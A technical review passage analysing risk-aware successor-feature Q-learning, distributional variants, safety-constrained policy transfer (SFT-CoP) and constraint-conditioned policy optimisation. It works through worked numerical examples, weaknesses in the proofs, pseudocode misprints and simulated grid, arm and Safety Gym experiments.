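The paper labels this result "Convergence of Covariance", but the proof covers only one application of the equation from an almost ideal starting point. This is because Σ̃ in the proof is the true spread of the totals around the estimated forecast, not a matrix that the agent has learned. If the agent reuses its own estimates, the same algebra gives an error of up to (2n−1)η over n steps. The score then multiplies this error by up to |β|/2 times the squared length of w.

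### RaSFQL, the tabular algorithm

Risk-Aware Successor Feature Q-Learning (RaSFQL) stores ψ and Σ in tables, one pair for each task so far. For a new task it copies the previous task's tables and starts with random weights w. At every step it does the following:

1. It scores all actions under all stored policies, using the current w. The policy with the highest score becomes the guide for this step. The agent takes the guide's best action, or occasionally a random one.
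2. It compares the reward it receives with φ·w and adjusts w to shrink the difference.
3. It updates the new task's tables. It computes δ with the action that GPI would choose at s′, moves ψ by a fraction of δ, and moves Σ by a smaller fraction towards δδᵀ plus the covariance at s′.
4. If the guide came from an earlier task, the agent updates the guide's tables too, this time using the action that the guide would choose at s′ for its own task.

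In the paper's grid experiment, the fractions in step 3 are 0.5 for the forecast and 0.1 for Σ. The slower rate for Σ presumably gives the forecast time to settle before its errors count as risk.

The published pseudocode does not match the formula. Both algorithm listings write the risk term as −β wᵀΣw, with the opposite sign and without the factor of ½. The appendix also gives a rule for choosing actions in the tests with a robot arm, and that rule has the right sign but still no ½. For the warehouse robots, with the reward equal to minus the hazard steps and β = −0.1, the three versions give:

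| Risk term | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| (β/2) wᵀΣw, the formula | −1 | −1.45 |
| −β wᵀΣw, the pseudocode | −1 | −0.10 |
| β wᵀΣw, the arm test rule | −1 | −1.90 |

If β is negative, the pseudocode as written produces an agent that seeks variance and prefers the erratic robot. But the agents in the experiments avoided risk with negative values of β, so β in the pseudocode probably stands for its magnitude. The missing ½ is harder to dismiss, because none of the three printed rules for choosing actions contains it. If the code matched those rules, a reported β of −2 corresponds to −4 in the formula and the theorems.

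### From tables to histograms

Neural networks make the residual method unreliable because it computes the variance from forecasts that are themselves estimates. Suppose the steady robot's one hazard step comes on its second transition, and after the first transition a network forecasts 3 hazard steps instead of 1. The residuals are then 2 and −2, and the estimated variance is 4 + 4 = 8. The true variance is 0, but the forecast error makes the steady robot look almost as risky as the erratic one.

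Forecast errors can also make the estimated risk too low. If the network forecasts 5 steps instead of 10 after the erratic robot's unlucky transition, and the forecast is correct again one step later, the residuals on a bad run are 4 and 5 instead of a single 9. The estimated variance falls from 9 to 0.1 × (16 + 25) + 0.9 × 1 = 5.

Gimelfarb and colleagues also identify double sampling as a problem. The agent uses the same transitions to update the mean and the covariance, which biases the covariance. A simple form of this bias occurs when you measure the variance of ten readings around their own mean. The result is a tenth too low on average, because that mean is calculated from the same readings and so lies closer to them than the true mean does.

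For larger problems they therefore use RaSFC51, which learns the distribution of each feature's total directly. It builds on the C51 algorithm (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017), which represents the return as a histogram with 51 fixed values. RaSFC51 has one histogram per feature for each state and action. The values are evenly spaced between the lowest and highest possible totals, φ_min/(1−γ) and φ_max/(1−γ), and the network outputs a probability for each.

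After a transition, the agent takes the histograms for the next state and the action the stored policy would choose there. It multiplies every value by γ and adds the feature it just observed. The shifted values usually land between the fixed ones, so the agent splits each probability between the two fixed values on either side, with more going to the nearer one. It then trains the network to output the resulting histograms. The agent computes the mean and variance of each feature's total from the probabilities and puts them into the same score as before.

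This removes the squared residuals. When the network wrongly predicts 3 for the steady robot, the histogram at the start copies a single spike at 3, so its mean is wrong but its variance is still 0. The splitting itself adds a little variance. In the arm task, where γ is 0.9 and the values for counting failures are 0.2 apart, it adds at most 0.01 per update and about 0.05 in total.

The agent still has to learn the histograms from its own estimates for later time steps, so they can be wrong too. They also require many network outputs. With 13 features and 9 actions, each policy's network has 5,967.

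### Treating features as independent

A separate histogram for each feature contains no information about how the features vary together. RaSFC51 therefore assumes that different features have zero covariance, which leaves only the diagonal of Σ. RaSFQL learns the full matrix and does not need this assumption.

A factory with two products shows what the assumption costs. Both products come off the same machine, so their output rises and falls in perfect step, and each total has variance σ². The figures follow from the formula for the variance of a sum, and Gimelfarb and colleagues do not give them:

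| Task | w | True variance | Variance from the diagonal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell both products | (1, 1) | 4σ² | 2σ² |
| Sell one, pay to store the other | (1, −1) | 0 | 2σ² |

The agent estimates the same risk in both tasks, so it is half as cautious as it should be in the first and avoids a nonexistent risk in the second. Which mistake it makes depends on the weights, so testing the policy on the source tasks may not reveal the mistake it will make on the target.

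If a task gives non-zero weight to k features, the true variance is at most k times the diagonal estimate, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This may help explain why Gimelfarb and colleagues found separate histograms effective in the arm task. Each task there uses only two of the 13 features, closeness to its own target and the number of failures, so the diagonal estimate is too low by a factor of two at most. Where a target lies in a risky area, the estimate is more likely to be too high, because runs that stay closer to the target also tend to fail more and the two features have weights of opposite sign.

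The agent could recover the missing covariances without learning the whole joint distribution by learning one extra histogram for each sum Ψ_i + Ψ_j. The variance of the sum, minus the variances of Ψ_i and Ψ_j, is twice their covariance. With 13 features, this would require 78 more histograms, for a total of 91, seven times the original number. Later researchers worked on the harder problem of learning joint distributions.

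### A loss of 20 once in a hundred runs

The other weakness remains even when the agent knows ψ and the full Σ exactly, because it comes from cutting off the expansion. Consider a policy that loses 20 with probability 1 per cent and otherwise returns 0. Its mean is −0.2 and its variance is 400 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 3.96. These calculations are also absent from the paper and follow from the definitions:

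| β | Exact utility | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.221 | −0.220 | 0.001 |
| −0.1 | −0.62 | −0.40 | 0.22 |
| −0.5 | −10.8 | −1.19 | 9.6 |

Suppose the agent can instead follow a policy that always loses 2. At β = −0.5, the certain loss is much better than the gamble under the exact utility, but the gamble has the better score. Making β more negative helps less than a designer would expect, because the exact penalty grows exponentially with the loss, while the score's penalty grows only in proportion to β.

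A change in the disaster can even move the score and the utility in opposite directions. Hold the variance at 3.96 and β at −0.1, and make the loss larger and rarer:

| Loss | Probability | Score | Exact utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | −0.40 | −0.62 |
| 40 | 0.25% | −0.30 | −1.25 |
| 80 | 0.06% | −0.25 | −10.5 |

The score improves down the table because the expected loss shrinks, and GPI would choose the last policy.

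The theorems still hold here because the gap is part of ε, but their guarantees are very weak. Theorem 1 multiplies ε by twice the number of remaining steps. Over 21 steps, the gap of 0.22 at β = −0.1 allows a loss of 9.3 in utility, even with perfect ψ and Σ. At β = −0.5 the allowed loss is about 400, although the worst outcome in the example is a loss of 20. For a given variance, the guarantee is weakest when the disaster is rarest and largest, which is when a designer most needs it.

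The score instead overstates the risk when large losses are common. If the loss of 20 happens in half of all runs, the exact utility at β = −0.5 is −18.6, but the score is −35, which is worse than the worst possible outcome. An agent using the score would then be too risk-averse.

A designer can limit the gap before training by choosing a small enough |β|. If all returns lie in a range of width B, the gap (the expansion's remainder) is at most about 0.016β²B³. To keep it below 0.1 with a range of 20, |β| must be at most about 0.028. At that setting, the penalty on a variance of 3.96 is 0.06, so the agent is close to risk-neutral. The bound covers every distribution on the range, so a designer who can rule out rare disasters could use a larger |β|.

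### Why not compute the utility exactly?

RaSFC51 could use the histograms it already has to compute the utility of the return exactly, instead of relying on the score. If the features are independent, this utility is the sum of the terms U_β[w_iΨ_i], each of which takes a short calculation on one histogram. The result is exact for any w and β, given the histograms and the independence assumption.

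Gimelfarb and colleagues considered this and rejected it for numerical reasons. When β is negative, the exponentials overflow near the lowest totals, exceeding the largest number the computer can store, and underflow to zero near the highest. Larger rewards or stronger risk aversion make both problems worse. In the arm task, the discounted failure total can reach 10 and each failure carries a penalty of 3, so at β = −4 the largest exponential is e¹²⁰, or about 10⁵². Single-precision numbers, the usual format for neural networks, only go up to about 3 × 10³⁸.

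The standard remedy is to subtract the largest exponent before taking exponentials and add it back after taking the logarithm. Gimelfarb and colleagues report that this helped relatively little, which is surprising because it removes overflow by construction. The histograms may be part of the problem, since the network's final layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero. If it assigns a probability of one in a million to a failure total of 10, that value alone brings the utility down to about −16 at β = −1. The exact utility is extremely sensitive to small probabilities that the network cannot estimate well. The score mostly ignores them, which makes it steadier but also makes it miss a real disaster.

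Gimelfarb and colleagues also discuss ways to improve the approximation, such as adding more terms of the expansion. The next term uses the third cumulant, a measure of skew. For the loss of 20, it moves the estimate at β = −0.1 from −0.40 to −0.53, closer to the true value of −0.62. At β = −0.5, the estimate reaches only −4.4, while the true value is −10.8. They write that they know of no closed formula for the later terms as functions of w. One exists, because every cumulant of a weighted sum is a weighted sum of joint cumulants, but with 13 features there are 455 distinct joint cumulants of third order and 1,820 of fourth order.

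Another option is to assume a different distribution of returns. The score is exact for normally distributed returns. Assuming a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, penalizes the same variance more, but for the loss of 20 at β = −0.5, it moves the estimate only from −1.19 to −1.57. Any formula that uses only the mean and variance gives the same value to a rare large loss and a common small one if their means and variances match.

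Their most promising suggestion is a mixture, in which the agent stores several sets of means and covariances and the probability of each. One set could describe ordinary runs and another the disaster, which would give the exact −10.8 for the loss of 20. The agent would still have to see the disaster to learn the second set.

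## 2022–2023: transfer under a separate safety constraint

The steady warehouse robot spends one step in the hazard on every run, so its cost has no variance, and penalizing variance won't make it leave the hazard. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats safety as a constraint instead of part of the reward, partly to cover risks that variance misses. Its method, Successor Feature Transfer for Constrained Policies (SFT-CoP), evaluates every stored policy on the new task, separately for reward and safety, and calculates a weight for trading one against the other. The paper's main theorem limits the loss in a weighted sum of reward and safety, but not how far the agent can fall short on safety alone.

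### Two sets of weights on one set of features

In SFT-CoP, every task has two weight vectors, which are applied to the same features φ. The reward is r = φ·w_r and the safety score is c = φ·w_c. If reward and safety depend on different measurements, the designer combines the measurements into one longer vector and gives the irrelevant entries a weight of zero. The agent stores only the successor features ψ for each policy. A new task can change w_r, w_c or both, and the dot products Q_r = ψ·w_r and Q_c = ψ·w_c give the policy's reward and safety on that task.

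In the theory, c lies between 0 and 1. For example, c can be 1 on every step the agent spends in a safe region and 0 elsewhere. The designer can turn a cost between 0 and 1 into a safety score by subtracting it from 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays safe forever has V_c = 1/(1−γ) = 10. The constraint V_c ≥ τ applies to the score counted from the start of the run.

Feng and colleagues point out that plain GPI doesn't ensure this. It compares only Q_r, so it picks an unsafe action whenever that action pays more. SFT-CoP compares a weighted sum instead:

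π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of [Q_r,i(s, a) + λQ_c,i(s, a)].

The weight λ sets how much safety counts relative to reward. At λ = 0 the agent ignores safety, and at λ = 1 it adds the safety score to the reward. For any fixed λ, the agent is using ordinary GPI on a task with weights w_r + λw_c, so the theorems of Barreto and colleagues apply to that task. Whether the agent also meets the constraint depends on λ.

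### The price of safety

Suppose the agent has two stored policies and the threshold τ is 6. Policy A earns a reward of 10 on the target task and has a safety score of 0. Policy B earns 4 and has a safety score of 8. This example, which is not from Feng and colleagues, is small enough that readers can follow their method by hand.

The Lagrangian of a policy is

L(π, λ) = V_r + λ(V_c − τ).

A policy with safety to spare receives λ for each spare unit, and a policy that falls short pays λ for each missing one. At a given price, let d(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches:

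| λ | L of A = 10 − 6λ | L of B = 4 + 2λ | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

A policy that meets the constraint incurs no penalty, so its L is at least its reward. Therefore, for any λ ≥ 0, d(λ) is an upper bound on the reward of every policy that meets the constraint. The tightest bound is the minimum of d(λ), which here is 5.5, at λ = 0.75. The λ that gives this minimum is the optimal dual variable, λ*.

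Strong duality holds when some policy that meets the constraint earns exactly this much. Neither stored policy does, because A misses the safety threshold and B earns only 4. But if the agent picks a policy at random at the start of each run, taking A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, its expected safety is 0.75 × 8 = 6, which just meets the threshold, and its expected reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5.

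Randomising is also why strong duality holds for CMDPs in general. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected safety and expected reward. A random choice between two policies gives a point on the line between their points, so the points fill a convex region. The best constrained policy lies on the region's upper edge, and λ* is the reward the agent gives up there for one more unit of safety.

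Proofs of strong duality usually assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to exceed the safety threshold τ strictly. Feng and colleagues state the condition with "at least τ" instead of "more than τ". This weaker version is enough for an environment with finitely many states and actions, because the upper edge of the set of achievable safety and reward scores consists of finitely many straight segments. With continuous states, the edge can be curved and can become vertical at the safest point. If it does, and the designer sets τ at exactly that point, no finite multiplier is large enough and λ* doesn't exist. Setting τ slightly below the safest achievable score is therefore prudent.

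### Proposition 1

Write λ* and λ_i* for the optimal prices of the target and of source task i, and λ̃ for the price that the agent uses. Let Q_λ be Q_r + λ(Q_c − τ), the Lagrangian counted from a given state and action. The value error ε now limits the errors in reward and in safety separately, and each source policy must be optimal for its own constrained task. Feng and colleagues prove that, for every s and a,

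Q^opt_λ*(s, a) − Q^π_λ̃(s, a) ≤ min over i of { (2/(1−γ)) × [φ_max‖w_r − w_r,i‖ + φ_max‖λ*w_c − λ_i*w_c,i‖ + |λ* − λ̃| + ε(1 + λ̃)] + 2τ|λ* − λ_i*| }.

| Term | When it is large |
|---|---|
| φ_max‖w_r − w_r,i‖ | The target and the source task reward different things |
| φ_max‖λ*w_c − λ_i*w_c,i‖ | The tasks have different safety rules, or safety has a different price in each |
| Distance between λ* and λ̃ | The agent has misjudged the target's price of safety |
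| ε(1 + λ̃) | The stored values are inaccurate, or the price multiplies their errors |
| 2τ × distance between λ* and λ_i* | The constraint is much harder to meet in one task than in the other |

The proof turns the Lagrangian into an ordinary value. If the agent receives λ(c − (1−γ)τ) on top of its reward at every step, the discounted total of these payments is λ(V_c − τ). The older results then apply to this adjusted reward:

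1. By the first GPI theorem, the combined policy loses at most 2ε(1 + λ̃)/(1−γ) against any source policy at the price λ̃. The factor 1 + λ̃ appears because an error of ε in Q_c counts λ̃ times.
2. Changing the price from λ̃ to λ* changes a source policy's Lagrangian by |λ* − λ̃| times its distance from the threshold, which is at most 1/(1−γ). The proposition doubles this term, which makes the bound looser but not wrong.
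3. By strong duality, a source policy that is optimal under its constraint also maximises the adjusted reward of its own task at the price λ_i*. The argument about neighbouring tasks then limits its loss on the target to 2/(1−γ) times the largest difference between the two adjusted rewards. Splitting that difference gives the other three terms.

The third step uses the same τ for every task. If source task i had its own threshold τ_i, the last term would become 2|λ*τ − λ_i*τ_i|.

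With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the error term allows a loss of 3.5 at λ̃ = 0.75 and 62 at λ̃ = 30. The loss of 62 is equivalent to only about 2 units of safety, because each unit of safety counts for 30 units of reward at λ̃ = 30. If the loss falls on reward instead, it can eliminate the whole return. An error of 0.1 in λ̃ adds 2 to the bound, however similar the tasks are.

### Estimating the price from the stored policies

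The agent could find λ* by training on the target task, but avoiding that training is the purpose of transfer. Feng and colleagues therefore search for the best price among the stored policies and their random mixtures, using values that the agent already has from ψ. Their Algorithm 1 starts at λ = 0 and repeats two steps. It finds the stored policy with the highest L at the current price. Then it moves the price against that policy's safety surplus and replaces any negative price by zero:

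λ ← max(0, λ − η(V_c − τ)).

The step size η shrinks over time. The weight on the safety constraint rises if the chosen policy is too unsafe and falls if it is safer than necessary.

In the example, with η = 0.2/t at step t, the algorithm starts at λ = 0 and picks A. A falls short by 6, so λ rises to 1.2. The algorithm then picks B for four steps. B has 2 to spare, so λ falls to 1.0, 0.87, 0.77 and then 0.69. At 0.69 the algorithm picks A again, and λ rises to 0.89. The swings shrink, and λ converges to 0.75.

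The preprint prints V_r instead of V_c in the equation for this update, the algorithm listing and the convergence proof. The symbol has to be V_c, because V_c − τ is the slope of the Lagrangian in λ. With V_r, the algorithm would pick A at λ = 0 and compute 10 − 6 = 4. That would push λ down, but λ cannot go below 0, so it would stay there forever. The experiments suggest that the code is correct. In the grid tests, the threshold was just below zero, so the printed update would have kept λ at 0 for any policy with a positive reward. Yet Feng and colleagues report fewer failures with the estimated λ than with λ fixed at 0. Their project page has a different misprint in the rule for the combined policy, with an argmin over actions where the paper has argmax.

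Under Proposition 2, the Lagrange multiplier converges to the best multiplier for mixtures of the stored policies if the step sizes shrink to zero, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. Step sizes proportional to 1/t meet these conditions. Proposition 3 covers an agent that estimates V_r and V_c by averaging sample runs. As the number of runs for each policy grows, the estimated multiplier approaches the set of best multipliers with probability 1. The proposition gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't establish how many runs are enough.

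Neither result shows that the estimated multiplier is close to λ*, the value in Proposition 1. Suppose the target task also allows a policy C that the agent has not stored, with a reward of 9 and a safety score of 7. The best constrained policy is then mostly C with a little of A, and λ* is 1/7, or about 0.14, but the stored policies still give an estimate of 0.75. At γ = 0.9, this difference adds about 12 to the bound, although no policy here earns more than 10. The estimate is reliable only if the stored policies come close to the highest reward achievable on the target task at safety scores near τ, and in that case the agent has less to gain from combining them.

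### A zero gap with the constraint broken

At λ = 0.75, policy A has a Lagrangian of 5.5, which equals the optimum, so its loss in the sense of Proposition 1 is zero. However, its safety score is 0, below the required 6.

In the example, suppose the agent chooses between the two policies only at the first step. At λ* = 0.75, GPI scores A at 10 + 0.75 × 0 = 10 and B at 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 10, so a rounding error decides which one the agent takes. At any lower λ the agent always takes A and breaks the constraint, and at any higher λ it always takes B and earns 1.5 less than it could. Finding λ* exactly doesn't solve the problem, because the optimal policy uses A some of the time and B the rest, while GPI always takes the policy with the highest score.

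Proposition 1 can't rule out any constraint violation at any value of the multiplier λ̃, even one deliberately set above λ*. If λ̃ is above λ* and the agent's Lagrangian value is at most g below the optimum, strong duality implies that the agent falls short of τ by at most g/(λ̃ − λ*). But the bound in Proposition 1 always contains the term 2(λ̃ − λ*)/(1−γ), so it can't limit the shortfall to less than 2/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 that is 20, and τ can't exceed 10.

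The first GPI theorem does better. Suppose one stored policy B has safety to spare and no policy can earn more than R_max. The combined policy must do at least as well as B on V_r + λV_c, apart from the error term. Since it can gain at most R_max − V_r,B in reward,

V_c ≥ V_c,B − (R_max − V_r,B)/λ − 2ε(1 + 1/λ)/(1−γ).

In the example, with R_max = 10 and exact values, this gives V_c ≥ 8 − 6/λ, so any fixed λ of 3 or more guarantees a safety score of at least 6. A λ of 3 is four times λ*, so the agent will probably give up some reward. Errors in the values raise the λ required. With γ = 0.9, λ must be at least 7 at ε = 0.05, and no λ is high enough at ε = 0.1. Feng and colleagues do not derive this inequality. It shows that the rule can guarantee safety, but only if λ is above the optimum, a stored policy is comfortably safe and the values are accurate.

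### Spending the same budget twice

The optimal λ depends on the state from which the agent counts reward and safety, so Feng and colleagues re-estimate it during the run, at every state or periodically. They use the same τ each time, which ignores any cost the agent has already incurred.

Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions and may spend at most 1 expected step in a hazard over the whole run. At each junction it can take a shortcut, which earns 3 extra reward but puts it in the hazard for one step. The robot has stored two policies. One takes only the first shortcut and the other takes only the second, so each earns 3 extra reward, spends one step in the hazard and meets the limit. Rewards and hazard steps are not discounted.

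At the first junction, both stored policies use exactly the permitted cost. Their surplus is zero, so Algorithm 1 leaves λ at its starting value of 0. Taking the first shortcut and then following the second policy earns 6, the highest score available, so GPI selects the shortcut. At the second junction, the agent re-estimates λ with a fresh limit of 1. The second policy again uses exactly the permitted cost, so λ stays at 0 and the robot takes the second shortcut too. It has now spent 2 steps in the hazard, twice the limit, though neither calculation showed a violation.

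The estimate at the first junction is partly at fault. Each stored policy satisfies the constraint on its own, but GPI joins the first half of one to the second half of the other. The correct penalty weight for the whole task is 3, because a possible policy takes both shortcuts and would be best at any lower weight. The estimate omits that policy because the agent hasn't stored it.

The agent could still have corrected the mistake by re-estimating at the second junction if it had kept track of the safety budget. After a step with safety score c, the threshold for the rest of the run should be (τ − c)/γ. Here that threshold would be zero, the Lagrange multiplier would rise to at least 3, and the detour would score at least as well as the shortcut. The updated threshold resembles the extra variable z that the entropic utility needs under discounting, because in both cases the best action depends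 on what has accumulated during the run.

Resetting τ can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose the constraint requires 6 safe steps in a 10-step episode. When only 4 steps remain, no policy can collect 6 more, so the weight on the constraint rises at every iteration of the algorithm. The agent ends up ignoring reward even if it has already met the requirement.

Feng and colleagues found that estimating λ less often led to more failures, so re-estimation seems to help in practice. But their tests allowed almost no unsafe steps. In the grid, a trap had a cost of 0.1, and the limit on total discounted cost was 0.000005. An agent with almost no allowance can't use it twice, so a test with a generous limit would be more informative.

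### The best stored policy that complies

SFT-CoP assumes more than ordinary GPI does. Safety, like reward, must be linear in the chosen features, which is a restriction only when the safety rule changes between tasks. An agent that doesn't know w_c must also learn it from the scores it observes, and may have to enter a new kind of hazard to discover that it is dangerous. The method also needs a discrete set of actions, which Feng and colleagues list as a limitation.

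The remaining assumption is that some mixture of the stored policies meets the constraint on the target. A mixture's safety score is an average of its members' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. This means that if a mixture meets the constraint, at least one stored policy meets it alone. Whenever the assumption holds, the agent can more simply pick the stored policy with the highest V_r among those with V_c ≥ τ and follow it for the whole run.

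Under this rule, if the agent accepts only policies with an estimated V_c of at least τ + ε, the one it picks is guaranteed to meet the constraint. Its reward is within 2ε of the reward of the best stored policy whose true V_c is at least τ + 2ε. The errors don't accumulate over time, because the agent never switches policies. By comparison, the inequality for V_c above subtracts more than 20ε for SFT-CoP with γ = 0.9.

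| | Reward | Expected safety | Meets τ = 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-CoP, price just below 0.75 | 10 | 0 | No |
| SFT-CoP, price just above 0.75 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Best single stored policy that complies | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Random choice at the start, A 1/4 and B 3/4 | 5.5 | 6 | Yes |

The mixture in the last row needs no new learning either. With one constraint, the best mixture uses at most two stored policies. Algorithm 1 also produces the right probabilities, since A's share of its picks, weighted by step size, tends to 1/4 and B's to 3/4. However, it discards these shares and returns only the final Lagrange multiplier. The mixture scores zero on safety in a quarter of its runs, which is allowed because the constraint applies only to the expected score.

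The simpler rules can't combine policies within a run, as GPI does. Combining them raised the return from 2.5 to 3 in the ore-and-wood example, and the gain may be much bigger in a large environment. In an ablation by Feng and colleagues, a version of SFT-CoP that estimated λ but didn't combine stored policies had about as many failures as the full method and collected less reward. They did not compare SFT-CoP with the best single stored policy that satisfies the constraint, so their results don't show how much of its safety comes from λ rather than from policies that were already safe.

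A cautious designer could use both. The agent would run the combined policy in a simulator, where violations do no harm, to measure its V_c, which Proposition 1 leaves open. If the combined policy failed, the agent would fall back on the stored one. This test requires extra runs.

### One policy for many thresholds

In the example, the lines for A and B cross at λ = 0.75 for any threshold τ between 0 and 8, because τ enters both Lagrangians in the same way. A designer who relaxes the threshold from 6 to 2 therefore gets the same multiplier and the same behaviour. More generally, all thresholds on one straight segment of the upper edge have the same multiplier, so a rule that uses only the multiplier produces the same behaviour for all of them.

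*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the reward stays fixed and the cost limit changes. One of its examples is a self-driving car that needs a stricter limit in a crowded city than on an empty motorway. The paper's method, constraint-conditioned policy optimisation (CCPO), trains a single policy that takes the cost limit κ as an input. The agent collects experience under a few limits and should then obey others without further training.

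CCPO borrows its form from successor features. It assumes that the values of the optimal policy for limit κ factor into

Q(s, a | κ) = ψ(s, a)·z(κ),

with one such pair for reward and one for cost. The similarity to successor features is looser than it looks. GPE evaluates a fixed policy, so its factorisation is exact. In CCPO, a new limit changes the optimal policy itself. No identity makes its values factor in this way, so the factorisation is an assumption about how optimal policies vary with κ. Yao and colleagues defend it on the ground that a feature vector with enough dimensions should be able to represent the values.

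Training has two parts. In the first, separate agents gather data, each under its own limit, and networks learn ψ and z from the data. The second part trains the policy in alternating steps:

1. For each of many limits, including ones without data, the algorithm finds the action probabilities that maximise estimated reward, keep estimated cost within κ and stay close to the current policy. The solution multiplies the current probability of each action by exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η) and rescales. Here η is a temperature, which controls how strongly the algorithm favours the best action. A convex optimisation supplies λ and η for each limit.
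2. The policy network learns to reproduce these probabilities by supervised learning, with κ as one of its inputs.

The multiplier λ appears again, but the probabilities change smoothly with it, so the agent can mix actions. If A and B have equal starting probabilities and η = 1, the formula makes B three times as likely as A when λ is about 0.89, which is the optimal mixture for τ = 6. A different threshold would give a different λ and mixture.

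Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on the violation itself, which Proposition 1 of SFT-CoP lacks. Their theory assumes that every entry of z(κ) is a polynomial in κ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most σ. If the N training limits divide the relevant range evenly, then with a chosen level of confidence

V_cost(κ) − κ ≤ q × B × σ × K × √M / N^b,

where V_cost is the expected discounted cost. M is the number of features, K is a cap on their size and q is a quantile of the normal distribution. B and b depend on the degree of the polynomial, and b grows with it, so a more flexible model benefits more from each additional training limit.

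This bound concerns the right quantity, but its assumptions are hard to check. The noise level σ describes optimal policies that nobody has found yet. The upper edge can also have corners. With the policies A, B and C from earlier, each additional unit of safety lowers the reward by 0.14 up to a score of 7, and by 5 after that. A low-degree polynomial rounds off such a corner, which introduces a systematic error, unlike the random noise in the theorem. The bound also doesn't account for errors in fitting the policy network.

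The experiments used simulated robots in two tasks. In Run, a robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for running in a circle but has to stay within a region narrower than that circle. CCPO gathered its data under cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, and Yao and colleagues tested it at 13 limits from 10 to 70. They compared it with standard safe-learning algorithms, adapted in two ways. Some received the limit as an extra input, and others interpolated or extrapolated from policies trained for the two nearest limits. The table gives the average amount by which the cost exceeded the limit, counting runs within it as zero:

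| Task | CCPO | Limit as input, SAC | Limit as input, DDPG | Interpolation, PPO | Interpolation, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 2.81 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 14.48 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 19.62 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 11.33 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 23.69 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the smallest average violation in every task except Ant-Run, where interpolation with TRPO was far safer and earned only about 5 per cent less reward. In Drone-Circle, one of the other four tasks, interpolation with PPO was almost as safe as CCPO but earned a reward of 393 against CCPO's 631. At limits outside the training set, CCPO's violations were 0.47 in Drone-Circle and 3.25 in Ant-Run, close to its overall averages. This is good evidence that CCPO generalises over this range, even though the violations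 are not zero.

Yao and colleagues also gave the TRPO method six training limits instead of three. Its average violation over four tasks was 12.49, compared with 0.69 for CCPO with three limits. The comparison leaves out Ant-Run, where TRPO had done better, and Drone-Run accounts for much of TRPO's average. Without Drone-Run, the averages are about 6.6 and 0.8, so CCPO still has a large advantage.

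The factored values matter most where the dynamics are difficult. When Yao and colleagues removed them, the average violation rose from 0.32 to 8.67 in Drone-Circle and from 3.13 to 10.66 in Ant-Run, but hardly changed in Ball-Circle, which has the simplest robot.

CCPO has to be retrained when the reward changes, so it does not replace SFT-CoP. SFT-CoP can evaluate its stored policies under any new reward that fits its features, but it adapts poorly to a new threshold. An agent that faced a new reward and a new threshold together would need SFT-CoP's ability to handle new rewards and CCPO's ability to handle new thresholds.

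Later papers have extended parts of this work. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, 2025) presents a policy that is learned entirely from recorded data and adapts to varying thresholds. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) covers training a safe agent in a controlled environment and moving it to one with different dynamics, a change that SFT-CoP's theory excludes. The constraints in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) place tighter limits on errors in estimated values and are unrelated to safety costs, despite the method's confusingly similar name. They could still be useful here, because smaller value errors would leave more of the safety margin intact.

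## 2021–2022: experiments in grid navigation, arm control and Safety Gym

In simulated tests from 2021 and 2022, RaSFQL and SFT-CoP both had fewer failures than ordinary successor features and still learned new tasks quickly. Neither avoided all failures while learning. SFT-CoP had fewer failures than RaSFQL when every step in a trap carried a small fixed cost, but the two were about equally safe when traps did larger damage at random.

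### Three simulated domains

Gimelfarb and colleagues added random dangers to two domains from the original successor-feature experiments, a grid called Four-Room and a robot arm called Reacher. Feng and colleagues reused these domains in 2022 and built a third in Safety Gym, a simulator for testing safe reinforcement learning.

Four-Room is a 13-by-13 grid divided into four rooms. The agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal and can collect 18 objects on the way, six from each of three classes. Every 20,000 steps a new task begins, and each class gets a new random reward between −1 and 1. The objects and traps stay in place. In the 2021 version, an agent standing in a trap has a 5 per cent chance of failing at each step. A failure brings a penalty of 2 and ends the episode. The objects in the bottom-left and top-right rooms are dangerous to collect.

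In Reacher, a two-jointed arm tries to hold its tip on a target. At every step it earns 1 minus four times the distance to the target, and random noise disturbs its motors. As in the original experiments, the agent trains on four of the 12 targets and faces the rest only in tests. Two of the training targets and four of the test targets lie at the centre of a risky circle. In the 2021 version, an arm inside a circle has a 3.5 per cent chance of failing at each step. Each failure carries a cost of 3 but does not end the episode, so an arm that holds a risky target for a whole 500-step episode fails 17.5 times on average.

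The Safety Gym robot has to reach a goal and can touch two buttons for extra reward, one in a safe place and one inside a trap. Over the four tasks, the reward is 1, 2, 2 and 3 for the safe button, and 4, 1, 5 and 3 for the one in the trap.

| Experiment | Cost of danger | Tasks | Steps per task | Random actions while learning | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room, 2021 | 2, with probability 5% per step | 128 | 20,000 | 12% | 30 |
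| Reacher, 2021 | 3, with probability 3.5% per step | 4 training, 8 test | 200,000 | 10% | 10 |
| Four-Room, 2022 | 0.1 on every step | 128 | 20,000 | 12% | 10 |
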